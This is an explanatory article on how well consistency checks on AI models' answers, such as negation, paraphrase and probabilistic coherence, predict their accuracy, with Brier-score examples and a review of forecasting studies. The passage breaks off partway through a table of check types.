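# How well consistency scores predict accuracy in evaluations of AI models

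## What is a consistency score, and how is it compared with accuracy?

A consistency score measures how well an AI model's answers to related questions fit together. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so the answers are inconsistent whether or not it rains. Accuracy measures how well a model's answers match the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. Researchers who build consistency scores hope that consistency, which is easy to measure, can help predict accuracy, which is often difficult and sometimes impossible to measure.

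Nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known. For example, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, generated 900 questions about events that resolve in 2028. Evaluators can grade answers to questions about past events, but a model may have seen the outcomes in its training data, and old questions may not resemble the new ones that matter. Before 2020, for instance, there were few useful past questions about pandemics.

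In chess, human skill limits how well people can check accuracy. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human, scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can see whether the engine wins its games, but no human plays well enough to say that a particular score of 0.3 should have been 0.1. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as a stand-in for a future in which AI systems outperform the people who would have to evaluate them. The paper also covers bail decisions, where accuracy is hard to check for a different reason. If a court jails a suspect, nobody finds out whether that suspect would have reoffended.

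### The general form of a check

Fluri and colleagues start from two relations. One of them, P, holds between questions. The other, Q, holds between answers. If a set of questions satisfies P, then the true answers must satisfy Q, whatever those answers turn out to be. A model that always answered truly would therefore satisfy Q as well, so the evaluator requires of a model *f* that

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

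In their football example, a team cannot win the 2026 World Cup (Q) without surviving the group stage (P), so the probability of P must be at least as high as the probability of Q. A model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage had at least one number wrong, though the check could not show which. The evaluator could detect the error from the tournament's format, without knowing anything about Argentina.

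A forecast can be a probability such as 50%, but the ground truth of a forecasting question is always yes or no. Paleka and colleagues therefore use only relations that hold both for every possible combination of outcomes and for the probabilities of any forecaster with a correct model of the world.

Software engineers had the idea decades earlier. Many programs have no practical "test oracle", which is a way to tell whether a program's output is right. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running such a program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to verify by hand that a path is the shortest. But if the links run both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints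 and rerun the program. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug. Fluri and colleagues present their method as an instance of metamorphic testing.

This is harder to do cleanly with language than with a network. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a project that collected 191 such relations from the research literature, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, but when the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In others, the rewording had changed the meaning of the question, or both answers were acceptable. Consistency scores for text therefore include some noise from the test itself.

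### Three families of score

Researchers have no agreed definition of consistency, as Novikova, Anderson and colleagues found in their survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025). Sorting the scores by what the evaluator changes from one question to the next is enough for comparing them with accuracy.

Some consistency scores check the logical relations between probabilities. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 0.7 to the same question about someone other than Trump. These probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about the next day's return on a stock. One model gave 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to either of these happening. The first two should add up to the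 third, but they add up to 0.7833. Probabilities are *coherent* if they satisfy the laws of probability when taken together. To measure the size of a violation, both groups use forms of the arbitrage metric, which is the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. This metric is practical because it puts the results of different kinds of check in the same unit.

Other scores measure invariance, which is whether a model's answers stay the same when the evaluator changes something that should make no difference. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question and recorded how often the model being tested picked the same option for all six wordings. A model that picks option 2 five times and option 3 once counts as inconsistent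 on that question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and compare the spread of answers with and without it. In chess, the evaluator can rotate or mirror the board in ways that leave the game the same.

The simplest consistency scores come from asking a model the same question repeatedly. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice, its self-consistency on that question is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the model answered "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra" twice, even though most of its answers would then be wrong. The score also depends on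 the evaluator's settings. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness, can exaggerate inconsistency by making the model use words it would normally avoid.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

For questions with one right answer, accuracy is simply the share that the model gets right. Forecasts need something else, because a forecaster who said 70% was neither right nor wrong when the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

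$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the event happens, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A model with one forecast with each outcome would average 0.29. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

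*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cautions that a low Brier score alone does not show how much information a model has extracted from an individual question. Suppose only one in ten of the events in a test happens. A forecaster who knows only that rate can answer 0.1 every time, scoring 0.01 on nine questions out of ten and 0.81 on the other, for an average of 0.09. That would be an excellent result on a set of evenly balanced questions, but here it takes no knowledge of any particular event. Comparing Brier scores between models is therefore fair only if the models answered the same questions.

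### Correlation, and which sign is good news

Researchers can compare consistency with accuracy across several models by calculating a correlation coefficient between the two scores. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the relation between the scores follows a straight line. It is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The Spearman coefficient is the Pearson coefficient computed on ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two scores rank the models.

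The Spearman and Pearson coefficients can differ a good deal. For example, four imaginary models might have average violations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 and Brier scores of 0.17, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. Spearman is 1 because the order is the same on both measures, but Pearson is about 0.80 because the last model's violation is so much larger that the points don't fall on a straight line. Real data can be just as lopsided. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. They report the Spearman coefficient. Even a coefficient near 1 should be read with caution, because the models may differ only slightly in accuracy, as these did.

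The sign of the correlation often causes confusion. Violations and Brier scores are both better when low, so a positive correlation between them means that greater consistency goes with greater accuracy. A positive correlation means the same thing when both measures are better when high, such as the share of questions answered consistently and the share answered correctly. But if the share of consistent answers is compared with a Brier score, a negative correlation is the encouraging result, because only the Brier score is better when low.

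### More consistent models, or more consistent answers?

"Consistency predicts accuracy" can mean that models with higher overall consistency also have higher overall accuracy. A model-level correlation tests this, using one consistency score and one accuracy score for each model. The claim can also mean that a single model's most consistent answers are the ones most often correct. An item-level correlation tests this across the questions put to that model.

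Authors often don't distinguish comparisons between models from comparisons between questions. Wu and colleagues, for instance, write that both models and individual questions with smaller shifts are more likely to yield correct answers, although most of their evidence concerns individual questions. Lunardi and colleagues explicitly ask whether more consistent models are more accurate, and they plot one point for each model on each benchmark.

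An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. Three models answer each of four questions ten times. Each cell gives a model's self-consistency on that question and whether its most common answer was right.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Mean self-consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5, right | 0.6, wrong | 0.6, wrong | 0.7, wrong | 0.60 | 25% |
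| Model B | 0.7, right | 0.7, right | 0.8, wrong | 0.8, wrong | 0.75 | 50% |
| Model C | 0.8, right | 0.9, right | 0.9, right | 1.0, wrong | 0.90 | 75% |

The model-level correlation, computed from the last two columns, is 1, so choosing the most self-consistent of the three models would also mean choosing the most accurate. Within each model, however, the wrong answers are more self-consistent than the right ones. A user who trusted only the answer that Model C gave ten times out of ten would be trusting its one mistake. When all twelve cells are pooled, right and wrong answers have the same average self-consistency, 0.75, so the correlation is zero.

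Question 4 accounts for much of the mismatch between consistency and accuracy. It produces a consistent error, a wrong answer that a model repeats across samples or rewordings, and better models repeat it more consistently. Wu and colleagues found clusters of questions on which the models they tested gave stable but wrong answers, and suggest that shared misconceptions from training may be the cause.

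In the reverse pattern, consistency predicts accuracy within each model but ranks the models in the wrong order. Suppose Model D answers one question in four correctly, with self-consistency of 0.9 on that question and 0.8 on the rest. Model E answers three in four correctly, with self-consistency of 0.6 on those and 0.5 on the one it misses. Within each model, self-consistency is higher on the correct answers. But D's average is 0.825 and E's is 0.575, so ranking the two by consistency would put the less accurate model first. The small study *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a similar reversed ranking between two language models that each graded written responses three times. The model that repeated its own grades more often, 97.3% of the time against 92.3%, agreed less well with human graders. Two models are too few to estimate a correlation, but they are enough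 to show that the order can be reversed.

Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to original questions with their majority answers over a set of paraphrases. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by only half a percentage point between the two. But the grade changed on about 16% of the questions, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

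The subject partly determines which claim a researcher can test. Question answering suits item-level work because every answer is right or wrong. Researchers there often report the AUROC instead of a correlation coefficient. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5, and Models A, B and C all get 0. Forecasting is harder to study at the item level because a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of a single probability. A sensible forecast of 0.7 will score 0.49 three times in ten through bad luck alone. Paleka and colleagues average over hundreds of questions and plot one point per forecaster, so their result is model-level.

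## What do a failed check and a passed check each prove?

A failed check proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. A passed check proves only that the answers are consistent with each other. They can still be false, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time it is asked.

A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the more answers it links, the less you learn about any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses the example of a lottery with exactly one winning ticket. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets and a model says of each one that it will lose. Together, the answers contradict the fact that one ticket wins, but 999 of them are right. If a true answer earns one point and a false one loses two, the model scores 997, compared with zero for declining to answer. With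 only two answers that can't both be true, the best possible score is 1 − 2 = −1, so declining both would have been better.

### Why incoherence costs accuracy

A wrong answer is harder to define for probabilities, because a forecast of 0.6 matches neither yes nor no. Nobody can observe an event's true probability to check the forecast against it, and for a one-off event such as an election it is debatable whether a true probability exists. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti avoided this problem by proving that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller total squared error however the events turn out. The coherent set is said to *dominate* the incoherent one.

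*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with two events, E and F, where E can't happen without F, like winning the World Cup (E) and surviving the group stage (F). A forecaster who gives probabilities of 0.95 to E and 0.55 to F is incoherent, and has a higher squared error in all three possible cases than a coherent forecaster who gives 0.6 to E and 0.9 to F.

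| What happens | Total squared error of 0.95 and 0.55 | Total squared error of 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| F but not E | 1.105 | 0.370 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 |

De Finetti worked with squared error (the Brier score), but the theorem doesn't depend on that choice. Predd and colleagues prove it for a wide class of "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Under squared error, which is proper, someone who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same person could lower the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by saying 0.65. The proof assumes that the rule is continuous and adds up separate scores for each question, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*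 (2021) shows that much weaker conditions are enough.

The "Dutch book" argument against incoherence shows that a bettor with incoherent probabilities can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Critics objected that losing money has nothing to do with whether beliefs are true. The philosopher Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, accepted the objection and argued from accuracy alone. He set out conditions that any reasonable measure of the accuracy of a degree of belief should meet, and proved that, on any such measure, for any incoherent set of beliefs there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world. For evaluators, this means the arbitrage metric indicates lost accuracy as well as lost money.

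The theorem guarantees only that some coherent set of forecasts beats the incoherent one, not that every coherent set does. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.9 to an event and 0.2 to its not happening, while another gives 0.5 to both. Only the second is coherent, but if the event happens, the first has the lower mean squared error, 0.025 compared with 0.25. Predd and colleagues also prove that no coherent forecast dominates another. Consistency checks therefore can't show which of two perfectly coherent forecasters is better, and only outcomes can settle that.

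### How much error a violation proves

For an event and its negation, the provable loss is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the stated probability that the event happens, *q* the stated probability that it doesn't, and *e* = *p* + *q* − 1 the excess over 1. Subtracting half the excess from each probability makes them add up to 1. If the event happens, the summed squared error falls by

$$(1-p)^2 + q^2 - \left[\left(1-p+\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2 + \left(q-\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2\right] = e(p+q-1) - \tfrac{e^2}{2} = \tfrac{e^2}{2}.$$

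If the event doesn't happen, it falls by

$$p^2 + (1-q)^2 - \left[\left(p-\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1-q+\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2\right] = e(p+q-1) - \tfrac{e^2}{2} = \tfrac{e^2}{2}.$$

The saving is (*p* + *q* − 1)²/2 either way. In Joyce's example, a player pays a penalty in dollars equal to the mean squared error. A player who states 0.6 and 0.2 would have been certain to save a penny by stating 0.7 and 0.3 instead. The formula gives the same amount, since (−0.2)²/2 is 0.02 over the two questions, or 0.01 on average.

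If a model states 0.5 and 0.6, the excess is 0.1 and the provable loss is 0.005 in total, or 0.0025 per question. If it states 0.8 and 0.8, the excess is 0.6 and the provable loss is 0.18 in total, or 0.09 per question. The loss grows with the square of the excess, so six times the excess produces 36 times the loss. The Brier scores of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested spanned about 0.019 from best to worst. The provable loss per question would be several times that range for a model that habitually answered 0.8 and 0.8, and about an eighth of it for one that habitually answered 0.5 and 0.6.

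A small violation therefore proves that the model has at least a small error, but the total error may be much larger. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't, and the event happens, its mean squared error is 0.305. Correcting the two probabilities so that they sum to 1 reduces the error only to 0.3025, and the check can't detect this remaining error.

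The correction also doesn't show which answer was wrong. It turns 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.8 may have been an excellent forecast for the event, with the model misjudging only the second question. The evaluator can say that any coherent pair would differ from the model's by at least 0.3 on at least one answer. Andrews and Sarkar prove more generally that their arbitrage profit equals the smallest amount by which at least one stated probability must change to make the whole set coherent. In their stock example, a gap of 0.0334 over three answers gives a profit of about 0.011, so at least one of the three was off by at least that much.

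The squared-error version also holds for larger sets of questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one lowers the summed squared error by at least the squared distance between the two, whatever the outcome.

The scoring rule does affect the size of the loss. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 sums to 0.9, and the pair 0.5 and 0.6 sums to 1.1. Both miss 1 by 0.1, so they prove the same loss under squared error. Paleka and colleagues think the pairs shouldn't count the same, since a model that calls the same event 89% likely in one answer and 99% likely in the other has changed the odds from about 8:1 to 99:1. Their arbitrage metric uses a logarithmic rule, which penalizes differences near 0 and 1 more heavily. It gives a violation of about 0.057 for the first pair and 0.010 for the second.

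### When a failure counts as proof

All this assumes that the relation being checked really holds between the questions as the model read them. In one set of supposed paraphrases from Fluri and colleagues, one question asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, and another asks about 100 casualties. Casualties usually include the wounded, so a careful forecaster should give the second question a higher probability, and the check would wrongly count the difference as an inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some unsound ones.

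They prefer "hard" constraints, which always hold, even though this means finding fewer errors. Software testers call this favouring soundness (every reported bug is real) over completeness (every real bug gets reported). Paleka and colleagues automatically generate thousands of question sets, too many to read, so they use a second language-model call to reject sets that don't fit the intended structure, for instance when the detailed conditions of one question aren't the negation of the other's. Andrews and Sarkar avoid most of the problem by dividing a stock's possible returns into four ranges and building every event from those ranges, so the logical relations between events are known in advance.

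Even a sound consistency check may need to allow for small discrepancies. In chess, an engine's score for a position should barely change after it plays its own recommended move, but a small change is legitimate because fewer remaining moves leave less uncertainty. Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which often answered in multiples of 5%. This rounding alone can produce discrepancies of up to 0.05.

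A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. A prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure if many people believe it, in which case the right answer depends on what the forecaster says. Fluri and colleagues note that their current framework doesn't cover such cases, because it puts each question to a separate run of the model and assumes that the truth stays fixed across runs.

A model can fail a consistency check for reasons that have little to do with its forecasting. In many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst violations on negated questions, the model overlooked the word "not", or understood the question but still reported the probability of the original event. If its forecast for an event is 10% and it answers 0.1 to both the original and the negated question, the answers add up to 0.2 instead of 1. The answer to the negated question is wrong, but the underlying forecast may be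 fine. The same mistake would go undetected if the forecast were 50%, because the two answers would add up to 1.

### Random variation or settled contradiction?

If a model answers 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to a paraphrase, it may be treating the two wordings differently, or its answers may vary slightly every time it is run. Either way, at least one answer is incorrect. But if the answers just vary between runs, averaging several runs might remove the conflict, and the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the wording mattered.

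Fluri and colleagues used a control to measure how many failed checks were due to random variation. In the main experiment, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo four wordings of each question and counted a strong violation if the highest and lowest answers differed by more than 0.2. In the control, they asked the identical question four times. With the temperature set to zero, about 31% of the paraphrase tests were strong violations, compared with 6% of the controls, so random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. Each answer was the median of three runs, and single answers would have varied more. The control covers only one fairly old model and one kind of check, but it takes so little compute that evaluators could run it for any model.

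Andrews and Sarkar reached a similar conclusion about a newer model, GPT-OSS-120B. Across five runs, 95% of its answers were identical, and averaging the runs made them only modestly more coherent, so most of its contradictions were stable. Yet they depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. Putting all 14 questions about a stock into a single prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, while asking them separately and adding an irrelevant remark sometimes increased it by an order of magnitude. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match anything one could call its beliefs. A failed check therefore proves a fault in the answers a model gave under one set of conditions. The consistency of chess engines also depends on conditions, as they commit fewer violations when they search more deeply.

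Paleka and colleagues allow for random variation by setting a pass mark. One of their two metrics is based on a hypothetical forecaster who runs a perfect simulator of the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. If the event's true probability is 0.5, each report has a standard deviation of 0.025, and the sum of two independent reports has a standard deviation of about 0.035. The sum would differ from 1 by more than 2.58 standard deviations, or roughly 0.09, only one time in a hundred by chance. So 0.5 and 0.59 just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 fail. The researchers chose 400 to set how strict the check is, not to estimate how much any real model varies. Fluri and colleagues consider a model unfit for high-stakes decisions even if its answers conflict only through randomness, because a user may see only one of them.

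### Coherent forecasters that know nothing

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass three of their ten checks. Working through the full list shows that it passes seven. In the table, A, B and C are events, and "B if A" means the probability of B assuming A happens.

| Check | What it requires | With 0.5 everywhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | A + (not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
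| PARAPHRASE | A = (A reworded) | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| CONSEQUENCE | A ≤ B, where A implies B | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| ANDOR | A + B = (A or B) + (A and B) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| AND | (A and B) is at least A + B − 1, and no more than either A or B | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| OR | (A or B) is at least as high as A and B, and no more than A + B | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| EXPEVIDENCE | A = (A if B) × B + (A if not B) × (1 − B) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |
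| BUT | (A or B) = A + (B but not A) | 0.5 ≠ 1 | Fail |
| COND | A × (B if A) = (A and B) | 0.25 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |
| CONDCOND | A × (B if A) × (C if A and B) = (A and B and C) | 0.125 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |

On a test with only the first seven checks, this forecaster would get a perfect consistency score despite its Brier score of 0.25. The choice of checks therefore strongly affects how well the score predicts accuracy, and some of the ten track accuracy much more closely than others.

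Adding BUT, COND and CONDCOND catches this forecaster, but with a small change it would pass all ten checks. Suppose it gives every basic question a probability of 0.5, treats the questions as independent, and calculates the combinations from that: 0.25 for "A and B", 0.75 for "A or B", 0.25 for "B but not A", and 0.125 for all three of A, B and C. These forecasts use no knowledge of the world, and the Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25.

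At the opposite extreme, Andrews and Sarkar describe a dogmatist, a forecaster certain of a single outcome, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1, and they are coherent for any set of events because they fully describe one possible world. The dogmatist would be wrong about eight of the 14 events the researchers built from the four ranges of return on any day when the return fell outside the top range. Its Brier score that day would be 8/14, or about 0.57, far worse than the score for always saying 50%.

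Consistency checks can't rule out a dogmatist without also ruling out a forecaster who knows the future perfectly, because both assign every outcome a probability of 0 or 1 without contradicting themselves. For example, there are 1,024 ways to answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions with certainty, and all of them are coherent even though only one has no mistakes.

Both kinds of failure have turned up in real models. Dragonevskiy trained small language models to avoid exploitable contradictions, and half the runs that trained for coherence alone collapsed into uninformative answers. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, showed almost no measurable incoherence and near-total confidence on most questions. Fluri and colleagues saw a milder case when they tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo would refuse bail to a suspect and then grant it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse criminal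 record. It did so for only 78 of 1,560 suspects, or 5%, but refusing bail to everybody would have produced no violations at all. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the records contained so few details that the model could apply simple rules, which are easy to apply consistently but needn't be legally correct.

A model can also pass many checks without being coherent. Suppose it gives each of three rival candidates a 50% chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities add up to 1, so a check that compares candidates in pairs finds nothing wrong, but all three add up to 1.5. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no known efficient method solves it in every case. Evaluators therefore have to use a sample of fairly small checks.

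### What twenty passes are worth

Passing a sample of checks does put a limit on how often the model violates checks of that kind. If the true violation rate is *v*, a model passes *n* independent checks in a row with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-v)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

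The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 checks without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 checks without a failure. With 20 checks, the approximation gives a bound of 15%, and the exact formula gives about 14%.

The upper bound on the failure rate assumes that the checks are independent, but checks that share a basic question aren't independent. If an evaluator builds 300 checks from the same 30 questions, the bound may be closer to 10% than to 1%.

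The bound also covers only the kind of check the evaluator sampled. When Fluri and colleagues swapped the positions of White and Black in 400,000 chess positions, Leela's score never changed by more than 0.75 on its scale from −1 to 1. The 3/*n* rule puts the rate of changes larger than that below about one in 133,000. But when they rotated or reflected boards without pawns, the score changed by that much in about one position in 5,000.

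Within one kind of check, the part of the input that the evaluator changes can matter just as much. The same paper reports tests of a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing one randomly chosen fact in each case hardly ever changed the prediction. Paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A long run of passes on random facts would have supported a low bound that was correct for random facts but not for the most heavily weighted ones.

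To infer accuracy from passed checks, the evaluator has to compare how likely the passes would be if the model were accurate with how likely they would be if it weren't. Suppose an accurate model always passes, and an inaccurate one passes each check 95% of the time. An inaccurate model then passes 20 independent checks with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so an accurate model is about 2.8 times as likely to pass them all. An evaluator who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 74% confident that the model is accurate.

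A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. In this example one failure would rule out the accurate model, which is too strict for real models that vary from run to run. If the accurate model instead fails 1% of the time and the inaccurate one 5%, a failure favours inaccuracy by 5 to 1, while a pass favours accuracy by only 0.99 to 0.95. It takes about 39 passes to offset one failure.

Passing a check is stronger evidence of accuracy when inaccurate models often fail that check. GPT-4 had strong violations on about 11% of negation checks but 59% of checks of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Suppose inaccurate models failed at those rates and accurate ones never failed. An accurate model would then be only 1.8 times as likely as an inaccurate one to pass five negation checks, but about 84 times as likely to pass five Bayes' rule checks. An evaluator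 with a limited budget should therefore spend it on Bayes' rule checks.

These calculations all assume that an inaccurate model's errors produce contradictions. If its answers are consistent despite the errors, the model passes every check, just as an accurate one would, so passing doesn't help distinguish the two. For example, a model that relied on an outdated poll could give the wrong candidate an 80% chance of winning, the other candidates a combined 20%, and consistent probabilities for every question that depends on the result. Repeating a question has the same weakness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still passes.

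### Are varied checks too hard to pass without knowledge?

Paleka and colleagues reply that a bad forecaster may pass one kind of check, but that a variety of checks should be difficult to pass "without a consistent world model". There is good reason to believe this, because they put each question to the model separately, so it can't adjust an answer to match its earlier ones. If hundreds of answers are consistent anyway, they probably come from a common source. For a model trained on a vast amount of text about the real world, the obvious source is what it has learned about that world.

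This reply assumes that the model's coherence doesn't come from a rule about the form of the questions, as the coin-toss forecaster's does. A model can follow such a rule without remembering its earlier answers. Evaluators could guard against this by also checking that the forecasts vary sensibly between questions, but a dogmatist's forecasts vary too. The reply also assumes that a consistent world model is usually an accurate one. Facts are consistent with each other, so learning more of them should reduce contradictions. But outdated information and popular misconceptions can also be consistent with each other, and a model can learn them from the same text. Training a model to pass the checks would weaken the inference further, because the training would be another possible explanation for the passes.

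How much these assumptions matter depends on how many inaccurate models have errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose one in ten does, and the other nine pass each check 95% of the time. Twenty passes then favour accuracy by 2.4 to 1, only slightly less than the 2.8 to 1 if none did. But more checks can never raise the ratio above 10 to 1, because one inaccurate model in ten passes them all. If the share is one in two, the limit is 2 to 1. Paleka and colleagues in effect reply that the share is small. Consistency checks can't test that claim, so researchers have to check whether consistent models were right on forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

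## Were more consistent language model forecasters more accurate in the first large test?

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built from the language models of the day and found that the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. The correlation between average consistency violation and Brier score, both of which are better when lower, was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on how the researchers measured violations. For individual kinds of check, the correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.92, so even the direction of the relationship depended on the check.

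The forecasters used OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have long since overtaken all of these, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Questions with known answers

The researchers needed questions whose answers were known but too recent to have been in the models' training data. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all of which resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and were originally scheduled to resolve in that period. The second condition matters because a question such as "Will the minister resign by 2030?" can close in 2024 only if the answer is yes, so a set that included early closures would contain too many yeses.

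They also made questions from news articles published in July and August 2024. GPT-4o classified 744 of 1,019 articles as suitable, and these eventually produced 221 questions. Questions made this way tend to have the answer yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. For example, an article reporting eight deaths in a listeria outbreak linked to deli meat became a question about whether the outbreak would cause more than five confirmed deaths by the end of August. To balance the set, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions with different names and places. A question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest became one about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane.

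The rewriting produced 4,763 questions, and the researchers used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look up the answers. They ended up with 2,621 questions and used 1,000 to measure accuracy. At least 779 of the 1,000 must have been rewritten versions, since only 221 came directly from articles. When the researchers tested Perplexity on questions with known answers, it was wrong less than 5% of the time. They chose the Brier score partly because it limits the effect of these errors. If an answer in the data is wrong, the Brier penalty on that question is at most 1, while a logarithmic score could penalize a confident forecaster without limit.

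Choosing questions after the event can reveal information about the outcomes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so questions made from later news will include few about its performance that year, although a forecaster working beforehand could have faced many. They recommend keeping only questions that the evaluator could have resolved whatever the outcome. The 2024 news set may not meet this standard, because the researchers dropped the roughly 44% of rewritten questions that Perplexity couldn't settle. This probably matters less for comparing forecasters than for judging any one of them, since they all answered the same questions.

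### Ten ways to link the questions

GPT-4o then combined the questions into sets whose answers must be related in a known way. Combining unrelated events can produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. So the researchers had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations by how much sense they made, and kept the best. They used ten kinds of check. In the table, *P* is the probability the forecaster states, and *A*, *B* and *C* are events.

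| Check | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | An event and its negation add up to 1 | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ |
| PARAPHRASE | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | $P(A) = P(A \text{ reworded})$ |
| CONSEQUENCE | An event is no more likely than anything it implies | $P(A) \le P(B)$, if *A* implies *B* |
| ANDOR | Two events add up to the same total as "both" and "at least one" | $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B)$ |
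| AND | "Both" is no more likely than either event, and at least as likely as their sum minus 1 | $\max(P(A)+P(B)-1,\,0) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(P(A), P(B))$ |
| OR | "At least one" is at least as likely as either event, and no more likely than their sum | $\max(P(A), P(B)) \le P(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\,P(A)+P(B))$ |
| BUT | "At least one" equals the first event plus "the second without the first" | $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A)$ |
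| COND | The first event, times the second given the first, equals "both" | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ |
| CONDCOND | The same with three events | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)$ |
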